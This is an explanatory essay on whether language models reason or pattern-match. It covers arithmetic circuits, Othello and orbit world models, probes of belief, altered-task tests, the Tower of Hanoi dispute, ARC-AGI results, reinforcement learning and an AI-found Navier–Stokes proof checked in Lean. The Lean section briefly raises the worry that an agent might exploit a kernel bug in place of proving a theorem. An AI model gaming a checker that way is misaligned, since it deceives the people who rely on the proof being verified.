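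Each rule is too vague to determine the answer by itself, but several together can. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, another numbers ending in 8, and a third numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the correct answer, satisfies all three.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". To test the idea, they switched off all the neurons that implemented one type of rule. Accuracy, initially 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that rule covered and by less on other problems, as one would expect if the model used many shallow rules. In the modular addition network, by contrast, every answer depended on the same few waves.

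The rules also explain some of the models' mistakes, which a method taught in school wouldn't produce if carried out correctly. When a model got a sum wrong, more rules applied on average than when it got one right, but their combined effect favored the right answer slightly less.

Nikankin and colleagues and Anthropic's researchers both found neurons or features for approximate size working alongside others that respond to exact properties of the numbers. Neither group found the method taught in school. Their accounts differ mainly in emphasis. Anthropic's researchers stress how widely the model reuses its parts, while Nikankin and colleagues stress that the parts are memorised rules.

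A collection of rules can also amount to a general procedure, if the rules cover every case and combine correctly. An estimate that is always within four of the true sum, together with the correct last digit, determines the answer. But the estimate has to stay this accurate as the numbers grow, so the model needs more rules, while the school method needs only the table of one-digit sums for numbers of any length. This growing need for rules is a better reason to call the models' method shallow than the fact that it consists of rules.

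### Whether models have world models

A world model is a system's internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged or changes, which it uses to produce its answers. Much of the debate began with Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it a board. Probes could recover the positions of the game's discs from the network's activations, which many people took as evidence that predicting sequences can produce a world model. A 2024 analysis found that the network used many separate heuristics.

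*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes are not enough, because several different descriptions of the board may be readable from the same activations. The researchers instead looked at how a trained network learns something new. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on 100 examples. If the network used the board, it should give the same label to different lists of moves that lead to the same position, and should usually distinguish lists that lead to different positions.

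In this test, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike after training on Othello games, while one with no Othello training scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained network scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. Training on Othello had not led the network to rely on the board when learning new tasks, even though its preferred move was legal about 90% of the time.

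They found a likely reason when they trained networks to draw the board. The drawings often contained mistakes, but the mistaken boards frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. A network can predict legal moves without getting the whole board right, so its model of the board can be cruder than a player's.

### Orbits without gravity

The same researchers also tested whether a network could come to understand gravity by learning to predict how planets move. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² above 0.9999).

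Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict forces, then used software to search for a formula that described its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The software found Newton's law every time when they tested a comparison model that received the true masses and positions.

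The network had therefore learned to predict orbits without learning a law of gravity that it could apply to a new task. Similarly, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict their positions accurately long before Newton explained why they move that way.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. The original experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so at the start of training the network's internal codes for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant ones. The network never fully learned which bins were close together. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the true coordinates from the codes, they got an R² of only about 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't work out the distances it needs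 to calculate forces.

They then trained transformers on simpler data, with one planet per system and positions given as ordinary numbers. They added small random errors to the inputs so that the networks would learn to cope with their own mistakes. What the networks learned now depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Past positions available | R² for reading the force from the network | R² for reading the shape of the ellipse |
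|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

There is a simple reason why two positions might favour Newton. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

and gravity determines the acceleration. A network with only two positions can use this formula. With a hundred positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it, which also gave better predictions.

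These results suggest that the original failure came partly from the set-up and not from a general inability of transformers to represent forces. However, the results rely on probes, which show that the force can be read from the network but not that the network could use it for another task. The researchers also knew what they were looking for when they limited the network to two positions.

Liu and colleagues' claim that the ellipse-fitting network effectively memorises the training distribution seems too harsh, because Kepler's ellipses also describe planets discovered after his death. But such a network would probably fail if a second star passed through the system, whereas one that computed forces from the positions of all the bodies could still predict the planets' motion.

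The orbit experiments also limit the argument that good prediction requires a model of the world. Training favours whatever predicts the data well, and several models of the world may do that. Asking which world model a network has, and what it can use that model for, is therefore more useful than asking whether it has one.

### Beliefs and self-monitoring

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) searched two openly available models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, for internal states that function in some ways like beliefs.

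The researchers gave the models questions along with false claims. For example, a prompt might say that, according to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, Fiat made the Infiniti QX, which Nissan actually made, and then ask who made it. While the model reasoned in writing, the researchers copied its activations into a separate run that began "Sure, I'll tell you about". They counted how often the continuation mentioned Nissan and how often it mentioned Fiat, then subtracted the Fiat rate from the Nissan rate. A positive result meant that the true answer was dominant inside the model.

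Gemma's typical result was 0.45 with no false claim. It fell to −0.22 when a false claim came from an unreliable source, such as an anonymous Reddit post, and to −0.40 when the source was reliable. Llama kept more firmly to the true answer, but it also shifted further towards the claim when the source was reliable.

The researchers then strengthened the representation of whichever answer the model had not chosen. This shifted the model's final preference in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50% by chance. Any shift in that direction counted as a success, even if the model's answer stayed the same. The results are therefore evidence that the internal states influence the answer, but they don't show how often those states decide it.

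The last experiment tested whether the models could monitor these states. Each model saw 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant a particular answer had been inside it, then labelled new questions itself. It was not told what the labels meant. The models' accuracy was between 34% and 54%, compared with 33% for guessing, and Llama was barely above chance on one of the two tasks. When the researchers inserted a representation of the false answer into Gemma without changing the text, it reported a high value for that answer on 47% of factual questions, up from 17%. Its reports therefore depended partly on its internal state.

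This is evidence for beliefs in a thin sense, meaning internal states that respond to how reliable a source is and affect the model's answers. The experiments concern single answers, so they don't show that the models have lasting beliefs or goals of their own. They also don't establish how a model uses self-monitoring to correct a belief. Claude's mistaken account of how it adds shows that a model can report some of its internal states better than chance and still be wrong about others.

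### Which kind of pattern matching?

The results support different readings of "pattern matching", sometimes within the same network.

| Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Modular addition, early in training | Retrieval of stored answers |
| Modular addition, later in training | A general procedure, for 113 numbers |
| Capital of the state containing Dallas | Retrieval of separate facts, a step that combines them, and a shortcut |
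| Choosing a rhyme in advance | A procedure that works towards a later word |
| 36 + 59 in Claude | A memorised table and rough estimates, reused in many contexts |
| Arithmetic in Llama 3 and other open models | Many shallow rules |
| Othello and the original orbit network | Shortcuts that suit the training task but transfer badly |
| Orbits with 100 past positions | A general method for ellipses, without a law of force |

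In its broadest sense, "pattern matching" covers all of these mechanisms, so it can't distinguish the wave method from a list of memorised sums. The experiments on beliefs and self-monitoring don't show whether a model is using a shallow rule or a general procedure, since a state that influences an answer could be part of either.

The small networks refute the claim that a network trained on prediction can only store and recombine its examples, but they don't show what training produced in a large language model. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use many more mechanisms for much harder tasks. Nikankin and colleagues doubt that findings about modular addition extend to general-purpose models. They cite work that found similar wave-like features in larger models doing ordinary addition, but they think these features are only part of the method.

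The failures of small networks don't necessarily carry over to language models either. The orbit network was trained only on coordinates, whereas a language model's training data includes many explanations of Newton's law. A language model might still fail to apply the law, but the orbit experiment can't show whether it does.

Most of the experiments in these studies examined how a network produces an answer in one go, but leading models now often write out long working first, which changes what shallow rules can achieve. A model that has memorised only the one-digit sums and can keep track of a carry can add 4,738 and 2,895 column by column, writing down 3, 3, 6 and 7 from right to left to get 7,633. Each step is a lookup, but together the steps carry out the addition method taught in school, which works for numbers of any length as long as the model makes no slips.

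## Performance on problems unlike the training data

The addition method taught in school works in any number base. In base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 62 in base 9:

1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine. Write 0 and carry 1.
2. In the left-hand column, 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. Write 0 and carry 1.
3. The carried 1 goes in front, so the answer is 100.

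Converting to base 10 confirms this. In base 9, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, 62 means 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and 100 means 81, which is 25 + 56. A system that had only learned the usual results of sums would answer 89, which isn't a valid number in base 9 because the digits only go up to 8.

Researchers can learn something about how a model gets its answers, without looking inside it, by changing details of a problem that don't affect the method for solving it. Such changes should make little difference to a model that has learned the method, but should lower the accuracy of one that relies on familiar examples.

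### Altered versions of familiar problems

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on eleven kinds of task, each in a familiar version and an altered one. The altered tasks included addition in unusual bases, programming in a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero, and chess with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped. The models did consistently worse on the altered versions. They also added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, although the method is the same in all four.

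A model might fail such a test only because it misunderstood the instructions. To check for this, the researchers also asked simple questions about the altered rules, such as which number follows 11A in base 11, where A stands for ten (the answer is 120). The models usually passed these checks and still got many of the sums wrong. But they often scored well above chance on the altered tasks, so they were not just repeating base-10 answers.

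*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy and colleagues, varied how likely the answer was as text while keeping the method the same. In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of one, "How" becomes "Ipx". To decode any message, the reader moves each letter back. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely sentences and only 13% when they were unlikely ones. For example, such a model might decode "the cat sat on the mast" as "the cat sat on the mat". McCoy and colleagues attribute the gap to pretraining, which rewards a model for producing likely text. In 2024 they repeated the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length. It did much better but was still more accurate on likely text.

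In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned questions from a popular school mathematics test into templates, so that a program could fill in different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered their scores more than changing the names did. The strongest models' scores fell very little.

The researchers also added irrelevant details to the questions, which reduced accuracy much more, by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for o1-preview. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of them are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185. This is good evidence that the models were partly following a habit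 of using every number in the question. Schoolchildren have the same habit, though, and the researchers didn't test any people for comparison.

These results are all for models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. Later models usually write out their reasoning, and doing so made models less likely to repeat remembered answers in the multilingual experiments described earlier.

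### Apple's puzzle study

A model that can write out its steps may still fail if there are too many of them. In June 2025 Mirzadeh and other researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which tested reasoning models, meaning models that write long working before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one.
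- In river crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom.
- In checker jumping, two rows of coloured checkers change places.
- In blocks world, a player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" (Apple, 2025) compared reasoning models with similar models that don't write out long reasoning before answering, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used less text. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

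Some details of the collapse seemed especially damaging to the claim that the models reason. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models started to write less working, even though they had room for more. Giving them a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. One version of Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The researchers suggested that the web contains few worked examples of river crossing with more than two pairs.

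Alex Lawsen replied to Apple's researchers in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. The reply pointed out that the researchers had counted models as failing river crossing puzzles that have no solution, because they involved six or more pairs and a boat that holds only three people.

The reply also argued that some of the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long to write. To move n disks, a player has to move the top n − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 disks back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves,

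M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes at least 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves. Apple's researchers asked for every move as three numbers, which takes roughly ten tokens, and allowed up to 64,000 tokens for the working and the answer together.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer alone | Fits within 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | about 310 | Yes |
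| 8 | 255 | about 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 40,950 | Yes, with little room for working |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 327,670 | No |

A score of zero on 13 or more disks therefore doesn't measure reasoning. The models did well when they could instead write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The reply concludes that the real question is "whether our evaluations can distinguish reasoning from typing". But the success with programs is weak evidence of reasoning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming textbook exercise and the models could have remembered the code.

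The best counter-reply is that the models' accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi had collapsed by ten disks, when the answer takes only about a sixth of the output limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles and let the models solve the Tower of Hanoi in short stages, which made length less of an obstacle. The models still began to fail at around eight disks. On river crossing, they found that Lawsen's criticism was right. When they used only solvable puzzles, models easily solved some with more than 100 pairs.

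Small slips could explain much of the remaining collapse. One wrong move spoils the whole solution, so a model that gets each move right with probability p solves an n-move puzzle with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, it would solve five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time, and ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, about three times in 100,000. On a graph, this would look like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model was equally good at every move. People would also slip somewhere in 1,023 moves if they had to write them down without touching any disks.

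The slips don't explain why models wrote out less reasoning on the hardest puzzles. Lawsen's reply attributes this to the models being somewhat aware of their length limits, which is plausible, since they sometimes wrote that they would stop listing moves. So the study shows that these models could not reliably carry out a long procedure by hand, which was an important limitation, but it doesn't show that they had no procedure.

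### Puzzles made to be new

The Tower of Hanoi is more than a century old, and every model's training data includes text about it. François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to be new to whoever attempts them, because he defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to cut out whatever lies inside the largest rectangle. Solvers need only basic ideas about objects, counting and shapes. Chollet wrote 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 of them secret.

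ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019, and language models scored poorly on it for years. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. By comparison, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of 1,729 people recruited online, who averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 (2025) uses the same format as its predecessor but usually requires the solver to combine several rules. ARC Prize tried the puzzles on more than 400 people and kept those that at least two people could solve within two attempts. eWeek gives the human average as 60%, at $17 per puzzle, while OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1% at $200 per puzzle. o3 scored 3%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025). ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model had reached 37.6% at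 $2.20 per puzzle by December 2025.

ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player isn't told what the controls do or how to win, and has to find out by trying things. Scoring depends on how many actions the player takes. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the score for each completed level is

(human baseline actions ÷ player's actions)²,

with a maximum of 115%. A player who needs 100 actions when the baseline is 10 scores 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that only actions count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves without losing points.

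| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the rule behind a few grids | Combine several rules | Learn a game without instructions |
| Average person | 64% | 60% | about 48% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| Early result for a leading model | about 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 3% (o3, April 2025) | 0.4% (GPT-5.5, 2026) |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The scores in the last row come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3. AI systems have solved each new version of the benchmark faster than the one before, taking about five years for the first and about six months for the third.

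### Memory between moves

Much of the sudden improvement on ARC-AGI-3 came from changing the scaffold. The original scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model had to work out the game again each time from what remained, including its brief notes. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the scaffold kept the model's reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it.

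ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on unpublished games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, for $26,098, and 99.9% with a scaffold that used OpenAI's memory settings, for $18,817. With those settings, it scored 96.7% even when the testers turned off its extended reasoning.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the official test, since the two models used different scaffolds. But its headline overstates the scaffolds' effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with similar memory settings, and Astra scored much higher than that even without those settings. The games differed, but a gap this large must be mostly due to the model.

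The memory settings also seem fair, because people who play the games remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use and rules out only scaffolds built for the test.

With the memory settings and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency. The baseline is demanding because it is the median among players who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who gave up. That also helps explain why the average tester scored only about 48%.

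Astra was much less cost-efficient than the human testers. ARC Prize paid testers about $12.78 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which at that rate would have paid people to complete more than 1,000 games. But cheaper systems are catching up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entries in ARC Prize's 2026 contest, whose winning programs can run offline, scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3.

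These results count against part of Chollet's case against language models, because they show that the best ones can learn a new skill from a little experience, which critics had long said they could not do. They don't show that the models are efficient by his full definition, which also counts what a system knew before it started. Counting actions measures what Astra learned during the game but leaves out its training. ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as generally intelligent, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

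### Lessons from babies and animals

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the field needs better experiments more than harder tests. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her lecture, she argues that AI researchers should borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. Those psychologists can't assume their subjects think like adult humans, and they have had about a century to learn from their mistakes.

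Her main warning is the case of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. People suspected a trick, but Hans could answer even when his trainer was away, and an official investigation in 1904 found his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping when he saw tiny, unconscious changes in the questioner's expression.

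Mitchell published her advice in *AI Magazine* in 2026 as six principles:

1. Watch for the tendency to see human qualities in anything that behaves a little like a person.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including one's own, and run control experiments to test other explanations.
3. Vary the questions, to see whether the ability survives.
4. Investigate how the system gets its answers.
5. Separate performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, which is what it is capable of.
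6. Study the failures, and publish negative results.

Control experiments have shown AI systems relying on unintended cues, much as Hans did. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell described a system that was good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It could also answer them without seeing the diagrams, because the wording of the questions revealed the answers.

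Her own team applied several of the principles to ARC-style puzzles. They gave o3 and two other models simple puzzles, each about one concept such as "inside and outside", and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When their grids were correct, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' other rules relied on the numbers that stood for the colours. These numbers were meant to be arbitrary, and people never saw them. Counting only correct grids would therefore overestimate how well the models understood the concepts.

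The same study also found that test results sometimes understated the models' ability. When the models had to work from pictures instead of numbers, they sometimes stated the right rule but drew a grid of the wrong size because of poor vision. The original ARC-AGI-3 scaffold also made capable models look hopeless by deleting their reasoning.

Astra's notes suggest that it would do better than o3 on Mitchell's test. They recorded where objects were, what the player was carrying, which way it faced and what each control did, which a human player would also want to know. But the notes come from different puzzles, and they alone don't show how often Astra won a level with a mistaken idea of its rules.

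Settling a question the way Mitchell proposes can take years. She describes a 2007 experiment in which babies seemed to prefer a helpful puppet to an unhelpful one. In 2012 another team suggested that the babies just liked seeing a puppet bounce, which had happened only in the helpful scenes. The argument continued until 2024, when 37 laboratories repeated the experiment with many more babies and found no significant preference. AI models go out of date in months, so nobody would still be using a model by the end of a 17-year debate about it. But a model, unlike a baby, can answer thousands of altered questions in an afternoon, so researchers could run most of Mitchell's controls on each new model as it comes out.

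### What a failure or a success can show

A model's failure on an unfamiliar version of a problem means little until researchers have given people the same version. Most adults would make mistakes adding in base 9, at least at first, even though they know how to add. Martha Lewis and Mitchell tested both people and models on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They rearranged some letters of the alphabet, or replaced letters with symbols, and showed the solver the new order. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models of the time did much worse. This is better evidence of shallow rules than the kiwi problem, because people faced the same change as the models.

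It also matters whether a failure lasts. Someone who understands carrying can usually correct a base-9 sum after a hint or with more time. If a model does the same, its first answer was a slip or a habit, but if it keeps giving the base-10 answer however much help it gets, it probably lacks the method.

A model's success on a test is hard to interpret because of contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. A model trained on the exact question may recall the answer instead of working it out. Mitchell also warns about what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, in which a model pieces together an answer from similar questions. Removing exact copies from the training data doesn't prevent this.

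Keeping the questions secret helps, but a model can still learn the test's format from its training data. ARC Prize found in 2025 that a Google model matched ARC's number codes to the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. This doesn't mean it had seen the secret puzzles, but it had an advantage over a person meeting such a puzzle for the first time.

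A model is less likely to have memorised the answers to a test that appeared after its training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model could not have memorised that game, but it had surely read about the first *Slay the Spire*, which is similar. Few problems are completely new to a model or a person, so a success is best judged by how much the problem differs from anything the model has practised.

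Comparing models' scores on the three ARC tests gives some idea of this distance. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The scaffold may account for some of that gap. Even so, a model can evidently become very good at finding rules in grids without being able to learn a simple game, and anyone who had seen only the first two scores would have expected a much higher third.

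## Whether models can go beyond the human work they learned from

People already knew the answers to nearly all the test problems described so far. But in 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades without success. If models can only draw on what people have written, that writing must have contained more than people had found in it.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is the most likely way for a model to go beyond the human work it learned from, because the model then learns from its own attempts. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

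### What repeated attempts reveal

Much of the disagreement concerns a measure called pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. A model that nearly always fails at a problem may therefore still be able to solve it.

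The number of tries can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves each in 1% of its tries. After reinforcement learning, it solves one problem in 90% of its tries and never solves the other.

| | Average success with one try | Average success with 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1% | 92% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

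Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared openly available models with 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one try, but the originals overtook them as the number of tries grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more problems within 128 tries than the trained version. In another experiment, training raised a model's single-try accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the model solved fewer of them within 256 tries.

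Lucky guesses don't explain the result. The researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of them found at least one with valid reasoning. The same pattern appeared on programming problems, where guesses almost never pass the tests.

Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the original model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found that it could easily have written them. They concluded that the original model's abilities limit what this kind of training can achieve. But this check covered only two problems. They also found that a model could exceed that limit by learning from a stronger model's solutions.

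Other researchers trained models for longer and reached the opposite conclusion, notably in a 2025 project called ProRL. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), they argue that models can discover genuinely new solutions, given unfamiliar tasks and enough training time. The survey calls the debate unresolved.

Both sides may be right about the tasks they studied. In the controlled experiments of *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning let a model solve more problems within 128 tries only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could already do. Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming tests, which pretraining covers well. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize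 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can take a model beyond its starting point.

Yue and colleagues suggested that models might also learn more by interacting with an environment. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested this with agents that use tools, giving them 64 tries at each problem. On two kinds of question, the trained agent solved ten problems that the original couldn't, and failed two that the original could solve. On mathematics, which the training left out, each agent solved three problems that the other couldn't. These gains are small, and the largest developers train much bigger models for much longer, so none of these studies shows what reinforcement learning did for the systems that proved theorems in 2026.

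The distinction between new abilities and greater reliability is also less clear for long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and a model gets each step right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10³⁰ tries, which in practice means never. If training raised its accuracy on each step to 99%, it would complete the proof in about 37% of its tries. Greater reliability on steps the model could already do would let it prove a theorem it couldn't prove before.

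Even if all of a model's abilities came from pretraining, they could still go beyond human work. A model with only pretraining can write texts that no person has written, and a few of them might contain a correct proof that nobody has found. Yue and colleagues' result concerns which stage of training an ability comes from, not whether people already had it.

A rare success is only useful to someone who can recognise it. If a system made 10,000 independent attempts to prove a theorem, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, there would be a 99% chance that at least one succeeded. But someone would then have to find a correct proof among thousands of wrong ones, and mathematicians now use software to do that.

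### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel uses fixed rules to check that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

A proof that Lean accepts can still mislead people if the formal statement doesn't mean what they think. If someone defined a prime as a whole number with no divisors at all, there would be no primes, and Lean would accept a proof of any claim about all primes. So people still have to check the definitions and the theorem statement.

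The kernel could also have a bug that lets a false proof through. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem, though he had not seen an agent do this without being asked. Mathematicians guard against such bugs by running important proofs through several independently written checkers. Breitner created one, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

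### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could prove whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must always stay smooth. If it doesn't, its speed grows without limit within a finite time. A real fluid cannot do this, so the equations would no longer describe one accurately.

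OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. The fluid starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth external force. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches, shrinking as it speeds up so that its energy stays finite. The hard part was making the terms in the equations grow without limit while cancelling precisely enough to keep the force smooth. The official problem allows an external force, so the proof settles it, but it doesn't show that solutions can break down without one.

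OpenAI's staff chose the problem after hearing a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, telling some groups of agents to prove that a fluid's flow stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. They also gave the system some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, without using an external force.

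After that success, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found its proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens, roughly 4% of the size of the Dolma training set. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

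Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous and also as directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions are fair. The agents found the proof, but people decided which problem should get more computing power and which earlier result the agents should build on.

The rumour turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. With help from language models, they had shown that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth external force. A dispute over credit followed. Nestor Guillen (2026) points out in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that Buckmaster gave considerable credit for the construction to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians who had been developing this approach for years.

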